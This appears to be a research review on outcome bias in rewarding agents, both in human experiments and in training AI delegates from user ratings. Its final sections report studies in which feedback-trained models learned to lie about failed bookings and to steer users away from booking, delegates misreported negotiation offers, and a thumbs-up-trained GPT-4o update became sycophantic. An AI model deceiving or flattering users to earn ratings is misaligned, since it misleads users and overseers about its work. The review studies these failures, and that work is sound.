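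The principals who rewarded both options equally may still have been biased. A principal who gives the bonus for any payoff above €5 is judging purely by results, but will give it two times out of three whichever option the agent picks, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Many principals seem to have done something like this, since each extra euro they received raised the chance of a bonus by two to three percentage points. Beating the other option raised it by a further 16 to 20 points. In the first pair, choosing the option that the principal preferred raised it by only 5 points, compared with 38 points among principals who hadn't seen the result.

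To estimate λ, Loewenfeld fitted the model to the choices of 62 principals, leaving out 11 whose choices were too erratic or too uniform. With a single value for everyone, the estimate was 0.59. Assuming instead that each principal was either completely biased or completely unbiased, about 66% were biased. Allowing biased principals to be less consistent than unbiased ones fitted the data better and raised that share to 80%. But the two-group split is a simplification, since when λ was estimated separately for each principal, 42% were above 0.9, 18% were below 0.1 and 40% were in between.

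Principals tended to have a lower λ if they did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, or if they took longer over their decisions. This fits Loewenfeld's view that principals reward the worse option by mistake and wouldn't want to on reflection. But the correlation could also arise because careful people have different ideas about what an agent deserves.

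### What agents expected, and what they did

The agents in Toulouse mostly anticipated how principals would reward them. Loewenfeld paid them for accurate guesses of their chance of getting the bonus after each choice and result. Their guesses were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 23 points for agents whose principals hadn't seen the result, so the bias if anything made principals easier to predict. Fitting the same model to the guesses gives a λ of 0.79, somewhat higher than the principals' 0.59. For the first two pairs of options, most agents expected a better chance of the bonus from the worse option when it usually won.

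Yet most of them chose the dominant option. Loewenfeld had predicted that agents would choose it less often if the principal would see the result before deciding. Only one of eight comparisons supported this. In the second pair, when the worse option usually won, agents chose the dominant option 68.5% of the time if the principal would see the result, compared with 81.6% if not. This is weak evidence, because eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

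Many agents may not have thought about the bonus until someone asked. Agents took about 15 seconds to make their first choice, whether or not the principal would see the result, and then 55 seconds to enter their guesses for the same task. If they had already worked out their chances, they should have been able to enter them quickly.

Agents chose again after stating their guesses. Among those who expected to gain from the worse option in the first two pairs, Loewenfeld found that agents with the lowest score on the reflection test always chose the dominant option, while those with the top score did so only 29% of the time. Economics students, who had all studied some game theory, were about 30 percentage points more likely than others to act on such a belief. These comparisons weren't among the planned tests, and the groups are small, with the 29% based on 14 choices.

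A sense of duty could also have kept agents honest. Loewenfeld argues that ordinary altruism doesn't fit, because many agents would have had to care more about the principal's money than about their own. But the sacrifice was small. At the published bonus rates for the first pair, choosing the worse option raised the chance of €10 by six percentage points, an expected gain of 60 cents. An agent might well give that up to avoid a choice they knew was bad, and we couldn't infer from this what the same agent would do for a large commission.

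### A larger test, with time to learn

Loewenfeld registered an online follow-up for March 2025, with a target of 880 participants (*Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3*, 2025). The plan was for half of them to play a game much like the one in Toulouse (*Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, Loewenfeld, 2025). In the other half, each agent would stay with one principal and make the same kind of choice 15 times, learning after each one whether it had earned the bonus. These principals would have more reason to reward good choices, because their bonuses could change what the agent did next.

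Under the plan, principals would also see a summary of their bonuses and the incentives these created, and could then change the bonuses. Loewenfeld reasoned that if people reward the worse option by mistake, they should correct it once they see the consequences. If they mean to reward success, they might change nothing or even reward success more.

The perverse incentives appeared again online among a broad sample of Americans, both in one-off encounters and when principals could influence their agent's later choices. Showing principals the incentives they had set and letting them revise their bonuses did not eliminate the problem. Inattention therefore can't be the whole explanation, though some principals may have corrected themselves.

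In this larger body of evidence, agents' choices did follow the perverse incentives, and agents who scored high on cognitive reflection accounted for the overall pattern. The same split had appeared in Toulouse in an unplanned analysis of a few dozen people, and it now looks much less like an accident of one sample.

### When the client's wishes should decide

In most negotiations neither strategy is dominant, and the right amount of risk depends on what the principal wants. Three experiments with 501 students in total tested whether ratings get agents to follow the principal's wishes. Clients first chose between a cautious and a risky option with the same average payoff. A decision maker learned which one the client had preferred, then faced a similar choice on the client's behalf. The client then rated the decision maker from 1 to 7. Everyone did this 12 times, with a new partner each time.

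In the first two experiments, clients saw both the choice and the result. The ratings did not affect pay in the first experiment but determined it in the second. In each experiment, some groups also saw a ranking of how well all the clients had done.

| Condition | Extra rating for respecting the client's preference | Extra rating for an above-average result | Choices that respected the preference |
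|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings don't affect pay | 1.15 | 1.72 | 75.7% |
| Ratings don't affect pay, ranking shown | 1.09 | 1.71 | 66.0% |
| Ratings affect pay | 0.38 | 1.78 | 76.1% |
| Ratings affect pay, ranking shown | 0.14 | 2.64 | 56.5% |

Without any ratings, only 66.7% of choices respected the client's preference. The ratings in the top row raised that share, even though luck affected them more than the decision did. In the bottom row, clients gave almost no credit for respecting their wishes and a great deal for good luck, and decision makers respected those wishes least often.

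The researchers conclude that the biased ratings caused part of the drop in compliance in the bottom row, because decision makers were more likely to respect a client's preference if earlier clients' ratings had rewarded them for doing so. But decision makers also saw the ranking, which may have changed their behaviour directly. It evidently did in the first experiment, where compliance fell by about 10 percentage points although the ratings hardly changed. Compliance fell by about 20 points in the second experiment, so perhaps half of that fall was unrelated to the clients' ratings.

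Comparing the first and third rows also weakens the case. When ratings affected pay, clients gave much less credit for respecting their preference, but decision makers respected it just as often. The comparison is imperfect because the first experiment took place online and the second in a laboratory. Still, if agents responded readily to biased ratings, decision makers should have respected the preference at least somewhat less often.

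The options in these experiments had symmetrical odds around the same average, so a client who looked only at the result would tend to rate both similarly in the long run. The bias mostly left decision makers free to follow their own taste, rather than pushing them towards a particular strategy. When ratings affected pay and clients saw the ranking, decision makers who shared the client's attitude to risk respected it 73% of the time, and those who didn't share it only 39%. The pay scheme may have added to this. The decision maker with the best average rating in a group of twelve received 80 units and the bottom four received nothing, and a contest like that can make people gamble whatever the judges think.

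In the third experiment, clients saw only the result and had to guess what the decision maker had chosen. Clients who wanted caution and clients who wanted risk both gave higher ratings to higher payoffs, in almost the same pattern. Yet the risky option seldom produced a payoff close to the average, so such a payoff should have reassured clients who wanted caution and made the others suspicious. Decision makers respected the client's preference in 62.5% of choices without the ranking and 66.9% with it, about as often as when nobody rated them in the first experiment.

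A change in how much risk agents take is hard to interpret because people often treat other people's money differently from their own. Pollmann and colleagues (2014) found that people took more risk when deciding for someone else, while other researchers have found that they took less. Researchers can attribute the change to the rater only if they compare agents who face different kinds of rating, as these three experiments did.

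### Does luck make agents work less?

Outcome bias might also discourage effort, if agents feel that principals won't notice hard work. Rubin and Sheremeta (2015), in *Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks*, tested something close to this with 216 American students. In each of ten rounds, a principal offered an agent a wage and asked for a level of effort from 0 to 14. The agent received the wage and could then choose any level of effort. Each unit of effort earned the principal 10 points, while an effort of *e* cost the agent e²/2 points. The principal could then pay up to 5 points to reward or punish the agent, who gained or lost ten times that amount.

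In one version, the principal's income depended only on the agent's effort. In the other two, the computer added a random number between −2 and 2 to the effort. The principal saw both the effort and the random number in one of these versions, and only their sum in the other.

Even when principals could see the effort, they adjusted their rewards and punishments to the random number. Wages and effort were both lower than in the version without the random number, and neither was higher when principals could see the number. Rubin and Sheremeta conclude that principals and agents were repaying each other for results as well as effort.

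The proposed explanation for the lower effort relies on each extra unit of effort costing more than the last. For an agent whose normal effort is 8, choosing 10 to make up for two units of bad luck costs an extra 18 points, while easing off to 6 saves only 14. But agents had to choose before the random number was drawn, so this could matter only through what they expected.

The finding is now in doubt. Loewenfeld reports that Davis and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce it. They suggested that the groups in the original study happened to behave differently in the early rounds and that these differences persisted. In a game where each side responds to the other's generosity, a bad start can keep wages and effort low for a long time. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that outcome bias makes agents lazy.

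### How much to make of agents who didn't respond

Other agents also did not change their choices when the result could bias their judges. In Ismagilova and Ploner's study of algorithms, agents invested the same amount whether principals rewarded them before or after the result. In the online election experiment, politicians took about the same risks whether or not voters would learn the result before the vote.

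It isn't clear that agents missed an opportunity in either case. The voters were only slightly biased, so the politicians had little to gain by catering to them. Ismagilova's agents, like those in Toulouse, had no feedback to learn from. For the third and fourth pairs of options, most of the Toulouse agents also correctly expected to do better by choosing well. These null results show that people don't automatically adjust to outcome bias when they first encounter it. We can infer much less from them about professionals who depend on their ratings for a living and have years to learn what gets them rated well.

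Exploiting the bias also takes more reasoning than understanding it. Brownback and Kuhn's agents tended to reveal good luck and hide bad luck, which requires only knowing that a win looks better than a loss. To exploit the bias in Toulouse, agents had to compare two options across three results, estimate the principal's reaction to each, and deliberately choose the option that was worse for the principal. It makes sense that mainly people good at this kind of reasoning did so.

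Loewenfeld concludes that outcome bias may do the most harm where sophisticated agents serve unsophisticated principals, as when ordinary savers choose a fund manager. Competition could make this worse if it puts the agents best at exploiting their principals in the most important jobs. He also expects that an expert with a stream of one-time customers would learn to exploit their bias, though he hasn't tested such a market.

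A capable AI delegate with many users would be in a similar position, but extending these findings to it is an inference, because all the agents in these experiments were human. A delegate might be able to work out which strategy will earn a good rating as well as any economics student, but it would act on that only if it had come to aim for good ratings. The Toulouse agents wanted the €10, whereas an AI delegate's aims depend on how its developers trained it.

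Feedback training could also lead a delegate to the same strategy without any such reasoning. If users give a thumbs-up to deadlines two times out of three and to haggling one time in three, training on those ratings would make deadlines more common. The agents who stayed with one principal for 15 choices are the closest human comparison, since they too could learn from whether each choice earned a bonus. But they could also reason about the principal, so their behaviour can't show how much a learner would learn from the bonuses alone.

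## When would luck in user ratings distort a trained AI delegate?

Suppose an AI delegate renegotiates a household's phone contract every year. It can accept the provider's standard discount, which always saves $60, or it can threaten to cancel. The threat saves $70 in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the provider ends the contract and the household loses $500. Threats therefore save 0.95 × $70 − 0.05 × $500 = $41.50 on average, and most households would want the delegate to take the discount. Whether feedback training would teach it to do so depends on how users rate it and how developers use the ratings.

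These conditions come from analysis, and the phone contract is an invented example. Nobody seems to have tested them by training a negotiating delegate on user ratings while varying only the luck in its deals.

### When luck averages out

Imagine first that users give numerical ratings in proportion to dollars. If a strategy saves E on average and saved x this time, a user with outcome weight λ gives a rating of:

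(1 − λ) × E + λ × x

Over many deals x averages E, so the average rating is (1 − λ) × E + λ × E = E for any λ. With a λ of 0.5, for example, a threat is rated 55.75 when it works and −229.25 when it fails, and 41.50 on average. Accepting the discount is always rated 60. Each rating of a threat is unfair to the delegate, but training on these ratings would still favour accepting the discount because its average rating is higher.

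Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Luck is hidden context if that input includes only what the delegate did. When developers fit a model to numerical ratings by least squares, its score for each option converges to that option's average value. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) notes that rewarding outcomes rewards lucky guesses, but the same guess earns nothing when it turns out wrong.

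Luck averages out only over many ratings, though. There is a 36% chance that 20 threats all work, and users who judge purely by results would then rate threats above the discount. After 100 threats, there is about a 4% chance that threats have the better average. A company with millions of ratings could easily detect a loss that happens one time in twenty, but perhaps not one that happens one time in a million.

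In research on other tasks, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with an earlier prediction that noisy rewards mainly slow down learning, as long as they remain informative. It also cites a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, who argue that noise does hurt performance. These studies looked at different kinds and amounts of noise, and none involved users who had just won or lost money.

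Luck also has to differ from deal to deal to cancel out. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick Chinese shares, using each portfolio's return over the next ten days as part of the reward. They warn that a model rewarded for returns alone tends to memorise the shares that did well during the training period and stop analysing the news. Their training data covered a single year, so a share that happened to rise would have looked good in many examples. A delegate trained on house sales during a boom might similarly learn to hold out for higher prices, and more ratings from the same boom wouldn't correct this.

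Sun and colleagues respond by having a second model score the reasoning behind each choice from 0 to 1. In one version, they multiply gains by 0.5 plus this score, and losses by 2 minus it. This reduces the reward for a lucky gain with poor reasoning, but it also means that good and bad luck no longer cancel out on average. Suppose the model takes an even bet to win or lose 100, and its reasoning scores 1. Its reward is 150 for a win and −100 for a loss, an average of 25, although the bet itself averages zero.

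### Thumbs-up ratings

Many products don't ask users for a numerical rating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that interfaces for AI agents collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which developers can store and use for training. A user who judges by results will presumably click thumbs-up when the saving passes some threshold, and the threshold can determine which strategy gets better ratings.

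| Users give a thumbs-up to savings above | Discount approved | Threat approved |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 0% | 95% |
| $50 | 100% | 95% |
| A personal threshold, spread evenly from $0 to $100 | 60% | 66.5% |
| A personal threshold, spread evenly from −$500 to $100 | 93.3% | 90.3% |

With a $65 threshold, a delegate trained to earn approval would always threaten to cancel. With a $50 threshold, it would learn to take the discount, but slowly, because the two approval rates are so close.

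The last two rows show why variety among users may not help. In decision theory, if a threshold is random and independent of the deal, the chance of passing it equals an expected utility, where the utility of each amount is the share of thresholds below it (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013, *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence*). Approval rates rank strategies by average savings only if that share rises in a straight line across every amount the strategies can produce. For the phone contract, this would require most users to approve of a deal that lost them $100. If nobody approves of any loss, a $500 loss lowers the delegate's approval rate no more than a $1 loss does.

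Star ratings have a milder form of the same problem. If users give five stars for saving $70, four for saving $60 and one for losing $500, threats average 4.8 stars and the discount averages 4. Users would have to give the $500 loss about −15 stars to make the two averages equal.

These examples assume that users judge purely by results. Someone who knows the odds and gives them some weight would value a successful threat at:

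(1 − λ) × $41.50 + λ × $70 = $41.50 + $28.50 × λ

This is more than $60 only if λ is above 0.65. Below that, the user values the discount more than even a successful threat, so no threshold can make threats more popular. Loewenfeld's principals in Toulouse fell on both sides of 0.65. If users resemble them, some would reward the threats and others wouldn't.

Most users of a delegate, however, won't know the odds. Judging by the result is reasonable for them and isn't outcome bias, but it leads to the same ratings that biased users would give, and training on those ratings has the same effect.

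### Choosing between two deals

If users or annotators instead compare one deal of each kind and judge by results, they prefer the threat 95% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gives the threat a lead of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 points. The lead would be the same whether a failed threat cost $5 or $5 million, because each comparison records only which deal was preferred, not how much better it was.

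Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in this way ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and find it slightly annoying to read about Pell Grants, which are for students on low incomes. The information is extremely valuable to the minority, but it loses most comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. In the phone contract, the extra $10 corresponds to the majority's small interest and the $500 to the minority's large one.

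Comparisons can also undervalue gambles with a high average value. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value between 0 and 1, but options above 0.8 yielded either double their value or nothing, with even odds. The learned scores followed the Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating another option, instead of the average value. A gamble worth 0.9 on average has a Borda count of about 0.5, while a safe option worth 0.79 has a Borda count of 0.89.

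Luck doesn't distort comparisons if it affects every strategy in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons rank options correctly when the random parts of their values are independent and have the same distribution, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. The phone contract fails this condition because only threats can go badly wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

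A reward model that is given the final saving as well as the conversation could still go wrong. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always prefers the better result will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing third in both cases. These rankings show the order of the results but not how far apart they are, which determines whether the gamble is worth taking.

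Inconsistent users would make this problem smaller. If people choose $70 over $60 only slightly more than half the time but almost never choose a $500 loss, their mistakes show that the first difference is small and the second is large. These mistakes might even stop threats from winning most comparisons. If users prefer the $70 deal to the $60 one only 52% of the time, threats win about 0.95 × 52% = 49% of comparisons overall, slightly less often than the discount. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal hardly distinguished between deals made by a strong and a weak delegate, so this much indifference to small savings is plausible.

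Whether threats win most comparisons also depends on how many users have a λ above 0.65. If these users always prefer a successful threat to the discount and everyone else always prefers the discount, they must make up more than 53% of users for threats to win most comparisons.

### When a dominant option can lose

The discount is not a dominant option, because it can never save $70. A dominant option is less vulnerable to this problem because, as De Santis and colleagues note, it will do at least as well as its rival in at least half of all comparisons if the two deals are independent. If two separate deals both used the rival, the second would, by symmetry, do at least as well as the first at least half the time. Using the dominant option in the second deal instead cannot lower that chance.

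In the earlier house sale, haggling gained $11,000, $6,000 or $1,000, depending on the kind of buyer. With the same three kinds of buyer, a deadline gained $0, $10,000 or $5,000 respectively, so haggling gained less with two of the three. If each strategy instead faces its own random buyer, there are nine equally likely pairs of results, and haggling gains more in six of them.

Loewenfeld's reversal therefore requires both options to face the same circumstances, and it can then be extreme. Suppose there are ten equally likely buyers, and option A earns $1,000 from the first, $2,000 from the second, and so on up to $10,000. Option B earns $900 more than A from each of the first nine buyers, but only $900 from the tenth. B has the same ten payoffs as A, each reduced by $100, so A is dominant even though B earns more with nine of the ten buyers.

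A developer might accidentally produce this pattern by running two versions of a delegate against the same simulated buyer and asking an annotator to choose between the results. Using the same buyer sensibly removes irrelevant differences, and it would speed up learning from proportional ratings, but with comparisons it also makes the reversal possible. Two users who bought from different sellers on different days are unlikely to produce the pattern.

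### Numerical ratings that turn into counts

Training can remove the scale of ratings, even when they are proportional. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes models overconfident when outcomes are random. They trained models to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event and rewarded them according to the probability they had given the actual outcome. In a simple simulation, GRPO drove the estimates to the lowest available probability when the true one was below 50% and to the highest when it was above. The average gap between estimated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.24 for ordinary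 GRPO and less than 0.01 for GRPO without the division and for two other methods, PPO and RLOO. A language model that predicted the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.29 for ordinary GRPO and at most 0.04 for the others.

Their models made forecasts, but the same arithmetic applies to the phone contract. Suppose a group contains four threats and four accepted discounts, and the provider reacts in the same way to all four threats. If the threats work, each threat earns a reward of 70 and each discount earns 60, so the standard deviation is 5 and each threat scores +1. If the threats fail, each threat earns −500 and each discount still earns 60, so the standard deviation is 280 and each threat scores −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes losing $560 count exactly as much as gaining $10. Because threats work 95% of the time, they score 0.95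 − 0.05 = +0.9 on average, and training makes them more common.

Drawing luck separately for each threat doesn't solve the problem in a group this small. In 81% of groups, all four threats work and again score +1. In groups with one failure, the threats' average score falls only to about −0.35, so across all groups they average about +0.75. Without the division, threats would average −9.25 and become less common, as they should.

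### Losses that appear after the rating

Now suppose a threat always saves $70 at first, but 5% of the time it also causes the household to lose a loyalty benefit, which costs $570 eight months later. The final savings are the same as before. If users rate the deal in the first week, threats earn 70 and discounts earn 60, so even proportional ratings favour threats. Collecting more of these ratings won't correct the error, because none of them include the later loss.

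This can happen even when users are unbiased. A user who knew about the risk and judged only the decision would give a threat 41.50, while one who didn't know about the risk would give it 70, however hard they tried to judge fairly.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes a way to deal with late consequences. It distinguishes foresight feedback, which depends on the user's prediction of what will happen, from hindsight feedback, which is based on what did happen. A user's prediction may rely on what the AI said, so a delegate could earn better ratings by making people too optimistic. The method runs many simulations of what happens after the conversation and trains the model on how good the consequences are for the user on average.

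If the scores are proportional to the user's gains and losses, this average brings back the harmless case. If raters instead choose between two simulated futures, they will again pick the one with the threat 95% of the time. The simulation also has to include the lost loyalty benefit, which a developer might not think to include.

Delayed losses make it harder to decide when users should rate a delegate. Rating before the result is known avoids outcome bias, but works only if the user can see the risks. Rating much later takes more of the losses into account, but luck can also influence the judgement more.

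### Training only on the best-rated deals

A developer may keep only the deals with the highest ratings and train the delegate to imitate them. Suppose the delegate has made 1,000 deals. In 900 it used a steady strategy that always saves $60. In the other 100 it took a gamble that saves $200 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, which averages $20. About ten gambles will pay off, and if users rate by results, those ten will get the highest ratings and make up the top 1%. A delegate trained to imitate them will always gamble, and its average saving will fall from $56 to $20.

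Selection can distort the delegate with much less bias than the phone contract required. A user who knows the odds values a winning gamble at $20 + $180 × λ, which exceeds $60 when λ is above 0.22. Even perfectly proportional ratings could cause the problem, because the developer discards the 90 losing gambles that would have balanced the ten winners.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this in a popular family of methods. One such method, the Decision Transformer, learns from recorded attempts to predict the next action, given the total reward the attempt went on to achieve. The user then specifies a high reward to get good behaviour. This works well when the same actions always lead to the same result, which is nearly true in many standard tests.

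The simplest example has three actions. The first always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is a worse gamble that never earns exactly 1. If the recorded attempts use the three equally often, a third of those that earned 1 did so by luck. A model asked for 1 will therefore choose the second action a third of the time, and its average reward will be −0.17. Even infinite data would not fix this, because the attempts in which the gamble failed never appear among the examples of earning 1.

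When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on this gambling game, its best average reward was −0.02 out of a possible 1. On a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, it won 57% of the time at best. Increasing the training data from 5% of the recordings to all five million steps didn't help. Their own method groups attempts so that an attempt's group doesn't depend on its luck, then labels each attempt with its group's average reward. This averages out the luck that remains when attempts are selected by their own reward. The method scored 1.0 on the gambling game and won 81% of the time on the puzzle.

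*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) trained models to imitate only what an agent could control. In very random environments, these models did better than models that imitated high-reward attempts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking for a high reward favours actions with unusually good best cases over actions with a high average reward.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the most reassuring result. Many developers of language models sample several responses, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. The model copies actions that succeeded partly by luck and can't copy the luck, but actions that succeed more often are still more common among the successes. For a single choice, the proportional improvement equals the square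 of:

(standard deviation of the options' success rates) / (average success rate)

The guarantee covers only what the developer counts as success. Suppose the delegate currently threatens to cancel half the time, and success means saving more than $65. The success rates are 95% for threats and 0% for the discount, so their average and standard deviation are both 47.5%. The formula gives an improvement of 100%, and the success rate does double, to 95%, because the delegate now always threatens to cancel. But its average saving falls from $50.75 to $41.50.

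If success means saving more than $50, the rates are 95% and 100%. The delegate then improves only slightly, accepting the discount 51.3% of the time instead of 50%. It learns more from a strict threshold, which separates the strategies more sharply, but Russo warns that this can harm performance on the true objective. Developers who want quick progress have a reason to choose the strict threshold.

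### Do people judge the decision after all?

Most of these cases depend on users judging by results, but some evidence suggests that people comparing short clips of behaviour judge the quality of the decisions instead. Knox and colleagues tested two theories of how people choose between clips. In the usual theory, people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In the other, they prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning that its actions were closer to the best ones available. Regret in this sense measures decision quality, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins a large reward.

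Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to reach a destination worth $50. Each move costs a little, coins and roadblocks change the cost, and hitting a sheep loses $50. The final dataset excluded people who had misunderstood the game and contained 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

Regret predicted these preferences modestly better than summed reward. It typically gave about a 57% probability to the choice a person actually made, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing (average prediction errors of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). When Knox and colleagues used the preferences to train agents, regret produced near-optimal behaviour more often than summed reward from small samples, and both produced it from large ones.

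Luck played no part in this game, since the van always went where the player sent it. Without luck, a clip's regret depends on the rewards collected and on how much the van's position improved or worsened. Participants preferred a van that was about to reach its destination to one that was about to hit a sheep, even if both had collected the same reward so far. That shows they considered what would happen next, but not that they would forgive a good decision that ended badly.

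The difference matters for completed deals. Knox and colleagues point out that the two theories make identical predictions when there is no luck and both clips start from the same position and run to the end. When a delegate has renegotiated a phone contract and no costs are still to come, the user has no future position to judge. Such deals therefore lack the feature that made regret the better theory in the van game. The remaining question is whether people discount luck, which the game couldn't test.

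Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by summed reward. That mismatch would matter for users who judge decisions rather than results.

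Users of a delegate will usually be less well placed to judge its decisions than the participants in the van game, who received lessons, practised the task and took a test. In the experiments where principals knew the odds and luck varied, results strongly influenced their ratings. The van game gives us reason to think that users can recognise a good decision, but little reason to expect that luck won't affect their ratings of completed deals.

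## What have AI systems trained on user feedback learned so far?

No published experiment seems to have trained a negotiating delegate on user ratings while varying only how lucky its deals were. Researchers have trained AI systems to book tickets, recommend products and forecast events, and some negotiators directly on the prices they obtained. Each experiment tests part of the argument about the phone contract.

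### Hiding a bad result

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to book flights, hotels, restaurants and events. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the newly trained model.

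Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted there had been an error, and within a few rounds it learned not to. It told some users that the booking had gone through. It asked others for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggested the trip might be a bad idea.

This partly resembles outcome bias, because an honest report of the error earned a low rating even though the assistant had called the tool properly and the error didn't reflect the quality of its work. The model couldn't prevent the error, so it learned to conceal it, much as Brownback and Kuhn's agents paid to hide the die after a loss. But because the tool never worked, the experiment can't show how much better users would have rated the same assistant after a success.

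The set-up also made lying attractive. Williams and colleagues told the simulated user that it doesn't like errors, and told the assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. They accept that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to lie from ratings, but not how often this would happen in a real product.

Filtering the training data helped only partly. When a second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful, the assistant no longer learned to falsely claim that it had made bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, a harmful behaviour that the filter often missed.

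AI delegates sometimes misreport negotiations even when nobody has trained them on ratings of their deals. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven bargaining games. In half of them, one side's delegate could consult a simulated user. Access to the user raised that side's payoff by 13.7% on average, but in 14.3% of games the delegate misled or improperly pressured the user. For example, one delegate reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48.

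This behaviour didn't correlate with how good the deal was, so a developer who looked only at payoffs would miss it. A user who hears about the deal from the delegate might reward it, because $52 sounds better than $48. Training on such ratings could make misreporting more common, as it did in the booking task, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this because they only compared existing models.

### Thumbs-up ratings from real users

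In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal probably contributed to this behavior. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

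The account gives no figures for how much the clicks mattered. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. Users rated replies by whether they liked them at the time. They usually had not yet acted on the replies, so luck in the outcome could not have affected the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

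Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off before its release, but OpenAI went ahead because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. The trial's measures included thumbs-up rates, so it relied partly on the same kind of judgement that had helped shape the model. A trial of the phone-contract delegate could mislead its developer in the same way, because users who approve of any saving above $65 would approve of nearly every threat.

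### When customers find out later

A developer could wait until users know more before asking for a rating. The *RLHS* experiments tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer, played by a larger model, had to ask about them. The customer needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and preferred to pay as little as possible. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the feature scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

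The simulated customers compared two chatbots either right after the conversation or after learning whether their purchase had the feature. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train Llama-2-7B, another small Meta model. The chatbot trained on immediate comparisons got near-perfect satisfaction ratings, but its customers scored −0.71 on average because it made false claims about the products. Training on the later comparisons raised the average to 0.18.

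The researchers then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on later feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning whether the purchase was suitable (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers who found that their television lacked 8K resolution learned that the chatbot, which had the correct information, had misled them. They were right to lower their ratings, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 in the first column isn't good evidence of outcome bias.

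If the shop's records didn't list the television's resolution, an honest chatbot would say so. A customer who bought it anyway might be delighted or annoyed when it arrived, depending on luck, even though the advice was the same. The *RLHS* experiments included products with some unlisted features but weren't designed to separate lucky purchases from good advice.

Later ratings are also a weaker check on lies about risk than on lies about features. A user can check a television's resolution by switching it on. But suppose the phone-contract delegate says that threatening to cancel is completely safe. In 95% of cases the threat works and the user never discovers the lie. In the other 5% the user loses $500, but might be just as angry with a delegate that had given an honest warning, so later ratings can also penalize honest delegates for bad luck.

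Telling users more about the alternatives has a similar trade-off. In one *RLHS* conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on later feedback mentioned the $950 model that had them, but not the $770 one. The customer bought the $950 model and would have found that it had the right racks, but would have known that the chatbot had concealed the cheaper one only after learning about it. Yet in Loewenfeld's experiment, principals who learned what the other option would have paid often rewarded the worse choice.

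The theory behind *RLHS* doesn't resolve this. Its main theorem concerns an evaluator who compares two futures. The further ahead the evaluator can see, the closer their choices come to the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores proportional to the total rewards in the two futures. Those rewards include the effects of luck, so the ideal evaluator in this theorem has an outcome weight of 1 and judges the full result rather than the quality of the decision.

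### Rewarded for a good experience

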